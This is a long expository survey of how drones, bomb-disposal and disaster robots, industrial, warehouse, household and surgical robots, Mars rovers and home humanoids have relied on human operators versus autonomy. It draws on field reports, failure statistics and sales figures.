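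Whitlock also reported that the radio or satellite link had failed or faltered in more than a quarter of the worst crashes. Aircraft usually survived losing the link. A Predator would follow a stored route home, which the crew had to keep up to date as the aircraft moved, because an outdated route might lead into a mountain or through someone else's airspace. Since the Predator could not land itself, the route ended in a holding pattern near the base, where the launch crew could try to take control by line-of-sight radio. The Global Hawk could finish its mission without a link, return, land on the runway and switch itself off, according to U.S. Air Forces Central, the command responsible for the Middle East.

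A well-documented failure involved the US Navy's Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter. On 2 August 2010, one lost its control link during a test flight in Maryland. It should then have returned to its airfield, but a software fault stopped it from doing so. It flew about 23 miles towards Washington and entered the restricted airspace around the capital before operators restored the link from another control station and brought it home undamaged. The helicopter flew without human input for part of that trip, but only after its automatic return procedure had failed.

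Officials and manufacturers described this automation in ways that are hard to reconcile. Rebecca Grant's *The Autonomy Question* (2014), an article for the magazine of the Air Force's main supporters' association, reports the Pentagon's position that all its unmanned systems were remotely operated and became truly automatic only briefly, "in extreme circumstances, such as a lost link condition". It also reports that the Reaper's manufacturer said the aircraft could be flown as "fully autonomous". The Pentagon's wording understates the role of autopilots, which routinely steered for hours under supervision. The manufacturer's claim makes sense only if it refers to flying, since people still chose the targets and interpreted the video.

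### Drones since then

The Air Force kept looking for ways to use fewer people. *Air Force Wants to Decrease Manning for Its UAVs* (2018) reported that Lieutenant General Steven Kwast, who ran the service's training command, wanted more intelligence and surveillance "for less people, for less money". Two years later the service still had too few drone pilots and sensor operators to meet its targets, according to *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2020), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. In the early 2020s the Air Force began using automatic take-off and landing on the Reaper.

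*Rethinking the Role of Remotely Crewed Systems in the Future Force*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, attributes the lack of overall staff cuts to commanders' repeated requests for more flying, which cancelled out any reductions. The institute argued that units would have to change how they organised and trained before automation could let them work with many fewer people.

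The clearest advance in flying without a link has come from much smaller and cheaper drones in Ukraine. A pilot wearing video goggles steers the drone, loaded with explosives, into its target. Jamming, hills and buildings often cut the signal during the last part of the approach. Newer models let the pilot mark a target on the screen, and then software on the drone steers it the rest of the way. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in March 2025 that this guidance raised the share of successful strikes from 10–20% to about 70–80%, so that one or two drones could do a job that had taken eight or nine. Her figures are wartime estimates, not results from a controlled trial. They describe the final approach, and people still found and chose the targets.

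On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service attacked Russian air bases with 117 small drones launched from lorries parked nearby. It said afterwards that some of the drones that lost their signal had carried on along a planned route under software control. President Volodymyr Zelensky said the operation had used a corresponding number of operators, or about one per drone, and had taken more than eighteen months to prepare. These are Ukraine's claims about its own operation. One operator per drone is far fewer people than a Reaper patrol needs, but each of these drones flew only once, and nobody had to maintain it afterwards.

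## Bomb-disposal and disaster robots: field reports and failure records

An autopilot steered the Predator drone for most of a flight, but the ground robots that American troops used in the same wars moved only while someone drove them. A drone met few obstacles in the air, while a robot on an Iraqi roadside had to get past kerbs, ditches and piles of rubbish, and go close to any pile that might hide a bomb.

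In its *Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap FY2011–2036* (2011), the US Department of Defense estimated that about 8,000 ground robots had been used in Iraq and Afghanistan. By September 2010 they had gone on more than 125,000 missions, and bomb-disposal teams had used them to detect and defeat over 11,000 improvised bombs. The ratio of roughly one bomb for every 11 missions is plausible because many missions involved checking objects that turned out to be harmless. The totals don't show how often a robot broke down and a technician had to walk to the bomb instead.

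### Driving a PackBot or a Talon

The best-known models were the PackBot and the Talon, a heavier robot made by the American company Foster-Miller. Both ran on tracks and had a jointed arm with a gripper. The PackBot also had flippers that helped it climb steps.

A bomb-disposal team usually stopped well short of a suspicious object. A technician used a control unit with a screen and joysticks (later PackBots used something like a video-game controller) to drive the robot forward, watching through its cameras. One camera showed the ground ahead, and another on the arm or a mast gave a closer view of the object. The technician then stopped the robot and moved its arm, often one joint at a time, to lift away whatever covered the object. If it was a bomb, the technician could use the robot to set down an explosive charge, then drive the robot clear before detonating the charge. If the robot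 got stuck, someone in a heavy protective suit might have to go instead.

The technician could barely judge distance from flat video, so the gripper could seem to be touching a wire when it was still several centimetres short. The controls gave no sense of touch, so the technician had to judge a grip by whether the object moved. Anything beside the tracks could be out of view.

Radio contact typically reached several hundred metres in the open, and less behind walls or hills. American forces also jammed radio signals to stop insurgents from detonating bombs remotely, and the jammers could cut off the robot too. Teams could then control the robot through a fibre-optic cable instead. A robot that lost its link generally stopped where it was, whereas a Predator drone would fly home. Stopping was safer than driving on without an operator, but someone then had to restore the link or fetch the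 robot.

Julie Carpenter interviewed 23 US military bomb-disposal personnel about their robots for her doctoral research at the University of Washington, which she finished in 2013. They described the robots as tools, but some had named them, and some had felt angry or sad when one was destroyed. Some also saw the robot as an extension of themselves and felt that its technical problems reflected badly on them, which makes sense if the operator controls its every movement. They told Carpenter that their feelings did not affect their work. She was less sure, and wondered whether attachment might make an operator hesitate to risk a robot. Her interviews cannot settle that question because she did not measure their performance.

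### The World Trade Center

Rescuers' first known use of robots in a collapsed building was at the World Trade Center in New York in September 2001, and operators steered every robot. Robin Murphy, who led one of the four teams that brought the robots, describes the teams' work in *Trial by Fire* (2004).

Only three models went onto the rubble during the search for survivors, from 11 to 21 September. Two were tracked machines the size of a shoebox, which drew power and sent video through a cable, or tether. The third, Foster-Miller's larger Solem, used radio. Rescuers called for robots eight times but used them only four times, to look into eight gaps in the wreckage. A robot spent an average of 6 minutes 44 seconds inside. On one typical 12-hour shift, the team searched for 13 minutes and spent most of the rest waiting.

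Each tethered robot needed two people, one to drive it and one to handle the tether. The handler pulled on the tether more than twice a minute, about once to stop it tangling and otherwise to help the robot over obstacles. The Solem was radio-controlled and had a safety rope instead of a tether. Seven minutes into its only run, it lost its radio link on the way back to the entrance. The rope broke when the team tried to drag the robot out, and they never recovered it.

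Operators struggled to understand what they were seeing. Paper and debris blocked the camera for an average of 18% of each run, and the robots often got trapped against obstacles just outside the camera's view. Even experienced operators spent about a tenth of the time adjusting the headlights, although they knew the camera corrected for brightness automatically. In one passage, the robot's camera showed three sets of human remains, but the people watching at the site noticed only one, and others spotted the rest later on videotape.

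None of this tested whether a robot could have searched by itself, because the three models had no interface through which a computer could control them. An earlier prototype of the PackBot had software that could turn it upright after a fall and detect skin colour, heat and movement, but that software was hard to transfer to the newer version. Murphy thought autonomous control was unrealistic at the time anyway, because the robot had hazards above and below it, little room to turn and no reliable light. She added that rescuers did not trust full autonomy, so some would probably have wanted an operator even if the software had worked.

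### How often the robots broke down

Murphy's student Jennifer Carlson classified 44 examples of such failures in *Analysis of How Mobile Robots Fail in the Field* (2004), drawing on 13 studies of robots in search and rescue and urban warfare. Carlson and Murphy (2005) then analyzed 10 studies covering 15 robot models. One was of robots at the World Trade Center, another followed 13 robots in regular use for two years, and the other eight were field tests by an evaluation office at Fort Leonard Wood, a US Army base.

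Their classification separates physical failures from human ones. A physical failure might affect the tracks, the sensors, the control system, the power supply or the communications. Human failures are either mistakes, in which the operator chooses the wrong action, or slips, in which the operator chooses the right action but carries it out incorrectly. Adjusting the headlights when it made no difference was a mistake, while steering too far and hitting a wall was a slip. A failure is terminal if it ends the mission and non-terminal if it only delays or degrades it. The classification also records whether someone could repair the robot in the field.

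Carlson found a mean time between failures (total time in use divided by the number of failures) of 6 to 20 hours, depending on what counted as a failure. If a robot is equally likely to fail at any moment, its chance of running for *t* hours without a failure is *e*^(−*t*/*m*), where *m* is the mean time between failures. The table shows this chance for means of 6 and 20 hours.

| Time in use | Chance of no failure, *m* = 6 hours | Chance of no failure, *m* = 20 hours |
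|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes, about an average World Trade Center search | 98% | 99% |
| 30 minutes | 92% | 98% |
| 12 hours | 14% | 55% |
| 24 hours | 2% | 30% |

A robot like this would usually get through a short search but often fail during a full day's work. But the formula overestimates how reliable robots are in rubble, since a single average can't describe both rubble and a test course. On the World Trade Center shift with 13 minutes of searching, both robots failed, each after about six and a half minutes. One track came off, probably because the heat had softened the rubber.

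Poor reliability meant that someone had to stay nearby. In one of the studies Carlson used, 94% of failures stopped the robot's task until someone repaired the robot. In two others, only two-thirds of failures could be repaired in the field. Ramviyas Parasuraman's *Few common failure cases in mobile robots* (2015) also describes failures after which someone has to recover the robot by hand or abandon it.

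The failure rates explain why crews stayed close to their robots, but they are not evidence that the crews had to drive them. A robot that chose its own route through the rubble would still have lost its track in the heat and needed someone nearby with spare parts.

It is hard to say how much reliability has improved since. *The Legacy of 9/11 for Disaster Robotics* (2016), published by CRASAR, the rescue-robot centre that Murphy directed, described newer robots as cheaper, easier to operate and more reliable, but gave no comparable figure. *Results of the Survey* (2017), which asked people who work with robots about failures, noted that actual failure rates were rarely available.

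### Fukushima

The earthquake and tsunami of 11 March 2011 cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), needed to know what was happening inside buildings too radioactive for people to explore safely.

iRobot donated PackBots and sent staff to train TEPCO's workers. On 17 April the workers drove two of them into the buildings of reactors 3 and 1. A pair was useful because one robot could watch while the other opened a door, which gave the operators a view that the working robot's own cameras could not. The robots measured up to 57 millisieverts an hour in the reactor 3 building and up to 49 in reactor 1's. At the higher rate, a worker would have reached the emergency dose limit of 250 millisieverts in a little over four hours. In reactor 2's building the next day, steam fogged the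 camera and the operators soon withdrew the robot.

Murphy's *Humans and Robots in Off-Normal Applications and Emergencies* lists the robots' tasks at Fukushima as opening a door, going inside, looking around and picking up objects. These were ordinary tasks for a bomb-disposal robot, but Murphy points out that failure or delay would have had much worse consequences than usual. Her 2019 talk, *A User-Centric Perspective on Robust Autonomy in Unstructured Environments*, adds that the operators had to cope with stress, jet lag, protective clothing and a major aftershock.

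Quince, a Japanese research robot, was better at climbing stairs but took more than three months to arrive. Keiji Nagatani and colleagues explain the delay in *Emergency Response to the Nuclear Accident at the Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Plants Using Mobile Rescue Robots* (2013). They first exposed Quince's electronics to gamma rays and found that ordinary commercial parts would last long enough. They then tested its radio at Hamaoka, a similar nuclear plant. The thick walls that hold in radiation also block radio waves, and the tests confirmed that a wireless link would be unreliable, so they gave it a communication cable. Meanwhile, TEPCO workers learned to drive the robot in a laboratory.

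Quince reached the plant on 20 June. On its first mission, the operators tried to take it down to the flooded basement of the reactor 2 building to install a water gauge, but the landing on the stairs was too narrow. In July, Quince measured radiation and sampled dust on the upper floors of the same building, and inspected cooling pipes in the reactor 3 building. On 20 October, it climbed to the fifth floor of the reactor 2 building. Its cable snagged on the way back and then failed, and the operators had to abandon the robot on the third floor.

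Quince needed its cable because of the shielding, but the cable also caused the robot's loss. At the World Trade Center, a second person could keep a tether from tangling, but nobody could stand in the stairwell at Fukushima to do that. Quince also could not find its own way down without a link. Software that could do so might have saved it, although the stairs and narrow passages would have made the descent difficult.

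Murphy's university said in 2014 that drone pilots turned off autonomy during disasters, and in a 2019 talk she said the same of robot operators in general. She explains this partly by saying that autonomous functions don't help if they are unreliable or unpredictable. The Fukushima accident prompted a US government robot competition, which tested such functions away from the radiation.

### Murphy's 34 incidents

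Murphy's *Disaster Robotics* (2014) collects what she could find about robots at disasters. According to Robohub's *New book on disaster robotics* (2014), it covers 34 incidents between 2001 and 2013, and the robots include drones and underwater vehicles as well as ground robots.

In an interview with the magazine Emergency Management, Murphy mentioned 13 terminal failures in these records and attributed "about 51 percent of the cases" to human error. The percentage is a share of failures, not of all deployments. Texas A&M University (2014), where she worked, reports that robots "rarely failed" and that human error caused over 50% of the failures. Murphy later said much the same.

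She probably included non-terminal failures in the 51% figure, because no whole number out of 13 comes to 51% (six is 46% and seven is 54%). If the figure is accurate to the nearest percentage point, she must have counted at least 35 failures. "Rarely" is hard to check, because 13 terminal failures would be a lot if each had happened at a different incident, but few if the robots had made hundreds of runs.

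Murphy added that much of this human error was the designer's fault, because the interface had not given the operator the right information. She and David Woods had expressed a similar view in the laws they proposed for people who build and deploy robots. Her point makes the 51% figure harder to interpret, since someone else might have counted the same failures as design faults.

The records have other weaknesses. Murphy had taken part in 15 of the 34 deployments, so she knew them well but was partly assessing her own work. She also co-chaired the Defense Science Board's study of autonomy, so the doubts about full autonomy expressed in that study are not independent of hers. According to iRevolutions (2015), a blog about technology in disasters that reviewed her book, she acknowledged that reporting was ad hoc and that some deployments might have gone unrecorded. She also warned that it was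 hard to tell whether a robot had missed a victim.

The records show that people steered robots at disasters, and they describe the difficulties in useful detail. Their biggest gap is the lack of a comparison group of autonomous robots, so they can't show how much better or worse these robots would have done without operators.

Responders also had trouble getting robots to disasters quickly, which better navigation software would not have fixed. The university reports that only one US urban search team owned a rescue robot, and that most robots used at disasters were borrowed. According to iRevolutions, the book gives an average delay of 6.5 days before a robot went into use, compared with half a day when the organisation in charge already had a robot or an arrangement with a group that did.

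CRASAR argued that responders preferred teleoperation for almost every task because they wanted to see what the robot saw and change the plan at once. Murphy wrote that many missions exist to let people look at a distant place in real time, so no advance in autonomy would remove the person from them. This argument is convincing for a search through rubble, where an engineer may notice a cracked beam that nobody had asked about, but less so for photographing every street in a flooded town.

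### Hurricane Ian and other recent deployments

Drones did a lot of that kind of photography after Hurricane Ian hit Florida in September 2022. Murphy, Manzini and Peres, in *Analysis of Human Errors in Small Uncrewed Aerial Systems*, examined the logs of 34 missions flown over four days. Crews usually flew by hand to inspect particular bridges or buildings, and used software to fly a regular path when mapping an area. Software did at least some of the flying on 20 of the missions.

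Murphy and colleagues found 51 human errors. Only three missions were free of error, 27 delivered their data late or in worse condition than they should have, and four failed. None of the errors damaged a drone.

Most of the errors happened on the ground. Crews made 13 errors while preparing to fly and 35 after the flight, mainly by handing over files with the wrong names or in the wrong format. The logs show only three errors during flight. However, the logs tracked tasks and data, so an error in the air that did not affect the pictures would probably have gone unnoticed.

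Three of the four failed missions began with a software bug. The drone flew the right path and took pictures at the right intervals, but the software had tilted the camera to the wrong angle after take-off. The pilot could have seen this on the display. Murphy and colleagues counted these failures as human error because the pilots did not notice the problem, and suggested that the pilots may have trusted the automation too much. On the fourth mission, the crew forgot to record any data and then missed this when checking afterwards. If the first three were counted as software failures, only one of the four would be attributed to human error.

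The figures from Ian can't show whether operators had become better or worse since Murphy's book, because they count errors per mission, including a misnamed file, while her earlier percentage is a share of failures. The observers were also involved in the work, since Murphy and Manzini managed the data at the site and spotted most of the errors. The logs do show that a drone could fly a mapping mission with little steering but still needed people to set it up, notice when something was wrong and turn the pictures into a usable map.

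Drones needed people to set them up before a flight and inspect their photographs afterward. At the eruption of Kilauea in Hawaii in 2018, a drone hovered instead of climbing to take its pictures because nobody had reset an altitude limit from an earlier flight, according to Murphy. *Robots to the rescue*, published by the US National Science Foundation, reports that a 20-minute flight after floods in Texas in 2015 could produce over 800 photographs, each of which took at least a minute to inspect, for a total of more than 13 hours of work for one person.

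Ground robots have changed more slowly. CRASAR counted 24 disasters between 2001 and 2016 where responders used them, mostly the same models that had been at the World Trade Center. After an apartment block collapsed in Surfside, Florida, in 2021, Murphy asked why responders were no better off operationally than 20 years earlier (Robotics 24/7, *Champlain Towers Collapse Demonstrates Need for Disaster-Response Robots, Says Expert*). In early 2025 she told Uncrewed Systems Technology that her field had initially assumed all its robots would be autonomous, but had found that people and robots had to cooperate.

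TEPCO still relies on remote control at Fukushima. In August 2024 it prepared to push a long telescopic device into reactor 2 to collect melted fuel, but stopped because workers had put the device's push pipes in the wrong order. It stopped again in September when the cameras failed. In November the operators retrieved a sample of about 0.7 grams.

A later experiment compared robot teams with and without a human operator, which the disaster records do not. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022) describes 16 missions based on an underground robot competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Teams of robots searched for objects and for mannequins that stood in for survivors. In some missions an operator could direct the robots, and in the others they worked without human input. The teams with an operator found more and went longer between safety problems,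 although both kinds of team did about equally well in routine conditions. Robots failed with and without an operator, and some failures needed an operator to resolve them. Operators stepped in to send robots to promising areas and to guide them through places where they tended to get into trouble. Even then, the robots usually drove themselves, which a PackBot at Fukushima could not have done.

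## Robots in factories, warehouses, homes, hospitals and space

Technicians steered the roughly 8,000 ground robots that the US military used in Iraq and Afghanistan. By the end of 2012, factories around the world had about 150 times as many robots, which worked without anyone steering them. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade association, estimated in World Robotics' *Executive Summary* (2013) that at least 1,235,000 industrial robots were in use, up from about 1,153,000 a year earlier. The estimate assumes that robots last 12 years, but a pilot study suggested that they might last 15, which would raise the total to 1.5 million.

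### Counting civil robots

The table gives the federation's sales figures for 2012. The last column is a judgement based on how each kind of robot usually worked.

| Kind of robot | Units sold in 2012 | Continuous operator? |
|---|---|---|
| Household (cleaning floors, mowing lawns) | About 1,960,000 | No |
| Industrial | 159,346 | No |
| Defence | About 6,200 | Usually |
| Field, mostly for milking cows | About 5,300 | Usually not |
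| Logistics | 1,376 | No |
| Medical | 1,308 | Yes, for most surgery |
| Other professional | About 1,900 | Varied |

The last five rows are what the federation calls professional service robots. They total 16,067, less than 1% of the robots in the table. Even if all of them needed an operator, more than 99% of the robots sold that year did not.

Household robots dominate that calculation, but even without them, at least 91% of the robots sold ran without a continuous operator. The share is lower when measured by spending, because professional robots, which might have needed an operator, were expensive. Buyers spent $3.42 billion on them, about $8.7 billion on industrial robots and $0.7 billion on household robots, so at least 73% of the spending went to robots that ran without a continuous operator.

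The defence figures are the least reliable. Military robots made up about 40% of professional sales in 2011, according to Computer & Automation's *Results of the study 'World Robotics 2012'*, and almost 45% in 2013, according to *Service robot market growing*. The federation first counted 5,453 drones sold in 2012. A year later it reported that drone sales had fallen by 12% to 8,500, which implies that about 9,700 were sold in 2012. It had apparently raised its earlier count by more than three-quarters. Including the additional drones lowers the 91% to 89%.

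Most civil robots therefore ran without a continuous operator, however they are counted, but this is little evidence of intelligence. *Where autonomy works*, by the research institute Epoch AI, counts a robot as autonomous only if it perceives its surroundings, makes decisions and acts without human control. This definition excludes the large majority of industrial robots even now, because they follow scripted or teleoperated routines. ISO's definition would include the scripted ones.

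### Factory arms

A technician usually programmed an arm with a handheld control box called a teach pendant. The technician moved the arm to each point in turn, such as the place for a weld, and stored the position of every joint. The controller then moved the arm through the same points for each car body, and the arm typically returned to each point within about a tenth of a millimetre.

Clamps held each car body in the same place, so the welding arm did not have to look for it. If a panel was missing and no sensor checked for it, the arm would go through its welding movements anyway. Some arms had cameras that located parts on a conveyor belt and shifted the stored movements to match, but engineers had decided beforehand which parts could appear and roughly where. A fence kept people away, and opening its gate stopped the arm, as safety standards required.

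This preparation cost about twice as much as the robots themselves. World Robotics estimated that the 2012 market was worth about $26 billion including software, surrounding equipment and engineering, three times the value of the robots alone.

A carmaker could spread the cost of a robot's programs and clamps over hundreds of thousands of nearly identical cars. A workshop that made a different product each week would have had to pay for new programs and clamps each time, which was often more expensive than paying a person. This probably explains much of the difference between industries. In 2012, American car factories had 1,091 robots for every 10,000 workers, and the rest of American manufacturing had 76.

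A prepared setting can still allow some variation, as it does for milking robots. The cow walks into a stall when she wants feed, the stall keeps her fairly still, and a sensor finds her teats so that the robot's arm can attach the cups. The robot has to adapt to each cow, but only within a small space and for one task.

### Warehouse robots

Kiva Systems, an American company that Amazon bought for $775 million in 2012, applied the same idea to moving robots. Its founders Peter Wurman, Raffaello D'Andrea and Mick Mountz described the system in *Coordinating Hundreds of Cooperative, Autonomous Vehicles in Warehouses* (2008). Squat wheeled robots brought whole shelving units to the workers, so the workers didn't have to walk the aisles to fetch goods.

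When a customer ordered a book, central software chose a shelf that held it and a robot to fetch the shelf. The robot drove across a grid of barcode stickers on the floor, reading each one with a downward-facing camera. The stickers let it track its position at all times, solving for this warehouse a problem that had occupied robotics researchers for decades. The robot drove underneath the shelf, lifted it and carried it to a station at the edge of the grid, where a worker picked out the book. The software kept robots from occupying the same piece of floor.

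People stayed out of the robots' area during normal work, so the robots did not have to detect pedestrians or predict their movements. Before retrieving an item that had fallen off a shelf, a worker had to tell the software which part of the grid to close. In 2019 Amazon introduced a vest that signalled the wearer's position to the robots so they could slow down and steer around the worker.

Workers still did the picking because no robot could reliably grasp everything that Amazon sold. Kiva automated only the transport, and the pickers did not operate its robots. If a picker took a break, orders would be delayed, but the robots could still drive.

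Machines like this have since become the largest group of professional service robots. The International Federation of Robotics (2026) counted almost 250,000 of these sold in 2025, including about 117,000 for transport and logistics. The 2012 count of 1,376 transport and logistics robots was probably far too low, as the federation acknowledged, so comparing the two figures exaggerates the growth.

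### The Roomba

A living room is much less orderly than a warehouse, and iRobot could not put barcodes on the floors of its customers' homes. Its 2012 Roombas therefore cleaned without a map and without tracking their position in the room. They used a few simple rules, such as spiralling outwards on open floor, following a wall for a while, and turning in a new direction after a bump. Sensors underneath detected the edge of a staircase, and another sensor detected especially dirty patches, which the robot then went over again.

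The method works because repeated passes make up for poor planning. Suppose a robot cleans a strip of width *w* at speed *v* for time *t*, in a room of area *A*. If it wanders at random, the share of the floor it has cleaned at least once is about 1 − *e*^(−*n*), where *n* = *wvt*/*A*. A robot that cleans a strip 17 cm wide at 30 cm a second sweeps an area equal to a 20-square-metre room in about six and a half minutes, but it has then cleaned only about 63% of the floor because many of its passes overlap. After 20 minutes it has cleaned about 95%. A robot with a perfect map could have finished in a third of the time, but the delay mattered little because few owners were waiting for the robot to finish. The formula ignores corners and furniture.

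Mistakes also did little harm. If the robot missed some crumbs, it might get them the next day, and if it got stuck under a sofa, the owner pulled it out. Jodi Forlizzi and Carl DiSalvo studied Roombas in people's homes for *Service Robots in the Domestic Environment* (2006) and found that people tidied floors and moved furniture to help the robot, much as factory engineers designed clamps to help theirs.

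Household robots had little success beyond cleaning floors and mowing lawns. The National Research Council had noted in 2005 that none of the successful service robots handled objects dexterously. World Robotics recorded sales of only 159 robots for assisting people with disabilities in 2012. Research robots that could fetch or fold things were slow and remained in laboratories.

### Surgical robots

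Surgeons could not hold a patient's organs as rigidly as a factory holds a car body, and they could not accept an error rate as high as the Roomba's. The da Vinci, made by the American company Intuitive Surgical, was by far the most common surgical robot, and the surgeon made every decision. The company reported that hospitals had 2,585 of them by the end of 2012 and used them for about 450,000 operations that year.

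The surgeon sat at a console a few metres from the patient, looked through a viewer at a magnified three-dimensional picture and moved two handles. Sensors measured the handles' positions many times a second, and a computer moved the instruments to match. The computer filtered out hand tremor and could scale movements down, so that moving a hand three centimetres moved the instrument one. The instruments stopped following the handles if the surgeon's head left the viewer. An assistant beside the patient changed the instruments.

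Software could not reliably do the surgeon's part. Tissue stretches when an instrument pulls it, blood hides it, and a patient's arteries may not be where textbooks show them, so a wrong cut was a real risk and could kill. Autonomy also offered less benefit than in a factory, because a surgeon would still have had to watch the robot, and the people choosing it were often surgeons who wanted a better instrument. Signal delay was negligible because the console was close to the patient.

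Surgery on bone was easier to automate than surgery on soft tissue because bone keeps its shape, so a plan made from a scan still fitted when the cutting began. Robodoc, which American regulators cleared for hip replacements in 2008, milled the cavity for the implant by itself. The surgeon planned the cavity, the surgical team fixed the leg in place, and the surgeon watched and could stop the robot. Robodoc made a serious, irreversible cut with more autonomy than the da Vinci had for the simplest stitch, which suggests that the predictability of the tissue affected how much autonomy a surgical robot had at least as much as the danger did.

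*Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (2016), by Homa Alemzadeh and colleagues, covers 10,624 reports made to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from 2000 to 2013, including 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 device malfunctions. Burnt or broken pieces of instruments fell into patients in 14.7% of the reports, and electrical arcing occurred in 10.5%. In 8.6%, an instrument moved or operated when the surgeon had not intended it to, which was a fault in the da Vinci rather than an autonomous action. From 2007 the rate of reported deaths and injuries stayed at around 83 per 100,000 operations.

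The reports don't establish how many deaths the robots caused, because a patient may die during a robotic operation for other reasons. They also miss some cases. In *Underreporting of Robotic Surgery Complications*, Michol Cooper and colleagues compared the FDA's database with court records and news reports and found eight cases that had not been properly reported to the FDA. Because the FDA's reports cover only robotic operations, they can't show whether surgeons would have done better by hand.

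Hospitals also used robots that talked to patients or encouraged them to exercise. Researchers often controlled these from another room without telling the patient, a method called Wizard of Oz. Maure and Bruno (2025), in *Autonomy in socially assistive robotics*, give technical difficulty as a common reason for this, along with safety and the wish to know whom to blame if something goes wrong. They also cite an earlier review which found that researchers seldom explained why they chose a particular level of autonomy.

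### Mars rovers

Radio signals take between about 3 and 22 minutes to travel from Mars to Earth, depending on where the planets are in their orbits. NASA's Curiosity rover, which landed in August 2012, has a top speed of about 4 cm a second. If someone on Earth had steered it by joystick at that speed, it would have travelled between about 15 and 105 metres between photographing a rock and receiving the command to avoid it. The National Research Council explains that an operator can control a robot directly only if the delay is short compared with the time in which the robot's motion changes. Even the 2.5-second delay expected for a robot at the Hubble telescope seemed too long for delicate work under direct control.

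Curiosity also had to land by itself, because the descent took about seven minutes and the signal nearly fourteen.

Controllers usually planned a Mars rover's work one day at a time. At the end of a Martian day, the rover sent pictures and measurements to orbiting spacecraft, which relayed them to Earth. Scientists chose what to study next. Drivers used the pictures to judge the ground, plotted a route and checked the commands. They sent the plan the next Martian morning, and nobody on Earth could intervene while the rover carried it out.

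Drivers could plan to leave more or less of the driving to the rover. In the simplest mode, they specified the movements for ground they had already inspected. The rover could also compare successive pictures to measure how far its wheels had slipped. In the most autonomous mode, it photographed the ground ahead, mapped the hazards and chose its own route around them. On 27 August 2013, Curiosity first used this mode to cross ground that its drivers had not been able to check, for about 10 metres of a 43-metre drive.

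Curiosity rarely drove autonomously. By early 2023, no rover before Perseverance had used autonomous navigation for more than 2.4 km in total, according to Vandi Verma and colleagues in *Autonomous Robotics Is Driving Perseverance Rover's Progress on Mars* (2023). Opportunity held that record, having driven about 45 km in all. Curiosity had driven about 29 km by then, so at most about 8% of its driving was autonomous. Autonomous driving was slow because the rover had to stop to compute a route, and after sharp rocks began to damage its wheels in 2013, its drivers had another reason to choose its path themselves.

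For the other 92% or more, the rover was still alone once it set off. In *Driving Curiosity* (2020), Arturo Rankin and colleagues at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory counted 738 attempted drives over the first seven years. Safety software prevented or cut short 116 of them, after which the rover waited for instructions. Stopping was a good response on Mars, where nothing was likely to run into the rover and losing a day was much less serious than losing the rover.

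Perseverance, which landed in 2021, has a separate computer for processing images and can plan while it drives. Verma and colleagues report that its navigation software assessed 88% of the 17.7 km the rover covered in its first Martian year. The rover once travelled 699.9 metres without a human reviewing its progress. People still chose its destinations. In December 2025 NASA tried using an AI model for some of the human drivers' work. The rover followed waypoints chosen by the model on two drives, after engineers had checked the commands in a simulation.

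### Surgical robots today

Autonomy has spread more slowly in operating theatres. In *Levels of Autonomy in FDA-Cleared Surgical Robots* (2024), Audrey Lee and colleagues reviewed the 49 surgical robots that the FDA cleared between 2015 and 2023. On a scale from 1 to 5, 86% were at level 1, where the robot assists while the surgeon keeps control. Only 6% reached level 3, where the robot can plan and carry out part of the task under supervision. Each model counts once in these percentages, although the dominant da Vinci is used in far more than one in 49 robotic operations.

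Laboratory robots have gone further. In 2025 a team led by Johns Hopkins University reported that its robot had clipped and cut the ducts and arteries of eight pig gallbladders without human help. The organs came from dead animals, so they did not bleed or move with breathing.

### Humanoid robots in homes

In October 2025 the American-Norwegian company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a humanoid robot for household chores, at $20,000 or $499 a month. In an earlier test by a Wall Street Journal reporter, a person in a virtual-reality headset controlled it for every task (Fortune, 2025). SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* reports that even with a human operator, NEO took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one piece of clothing, and almost fell while closing a dishwasher.

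1X has been open about NEO's reliance on human operators. According to Robotics 24/7's *1X announces NEO consumer-ready humanoid robot pre-order details, with $200 deposit*, the owner can book a "1X Expert" to guide NEO through a chore it has not learned. SMARTmania adds that the owner has to let the expert in for each session, and that lights on the robot's head change colour while someone is controlling it. The company promises to blur people in the video and to keep the robot out of rooms the owner has closed to it.

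1X also claims that a new AI model lets NEO generate its own actions in countless situations, but this claim comes from a press release, not a test by outsiders. In 2026 the company had still not specified which functions would be fully autonomous at launch, according to OODA Loop's *1X NEO household robot set to launch by the end of 2026*.

Tau Robotics, a San Francisco startup, sells cleaning visits by its robots rather than the robots themselves. In July 2026 it began a pilot open to 1,000 households, charging $30 an hour and using robots that cost $50,000 each to make, according to CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* (2026). An MIT Technology Review reporter booked a visit without at first saying who they were, and Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Tests Humanoid Robot Cleaning Service in San Francisco* (2026) summarises the results. The robot had trouble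 with the front steps, stalled repeatedly and left before the hour was up. Tau said heat had shut down the remote operator's equipment. A second visit went better, although the robot left taps dripping and knocked things over. One of Tau's founders said the robot could already vacuum and mop without help.

Both companies use what their operators do to train the software that is supposed to replace them. A robot may therefore have an operator for a task it can partly do alone, because the company wants the data. Makers of bomb-disposal robots did not have this reason to employ operators in 2012.

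The best figures for humanoids working unaided in homes come from another manufacturer, Figure. It tested its robots on tidying a living room, folding towels and making beds in 30 homes they had never been in, and reported that they completed 56% of the trials. An otherwise comparable model that was not trained on Figure's recordings of human behaviour completed 9%. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that nobody has independently reviewed these results. If a robot had a 56% chance of completing each chore, and success at one did not affect the others, it would complete a list of three only about 18% of the time.

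Figure's robots have done steadier work in a factory. BMW says that one helped build more than 30,000 cars in 2025, moving over 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours. Although the robot had legs and a modern AI model, its only job was to place sheet-metal parts for welding, and Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* notes that BMW's account also mentions extra safety barriers and partitions.

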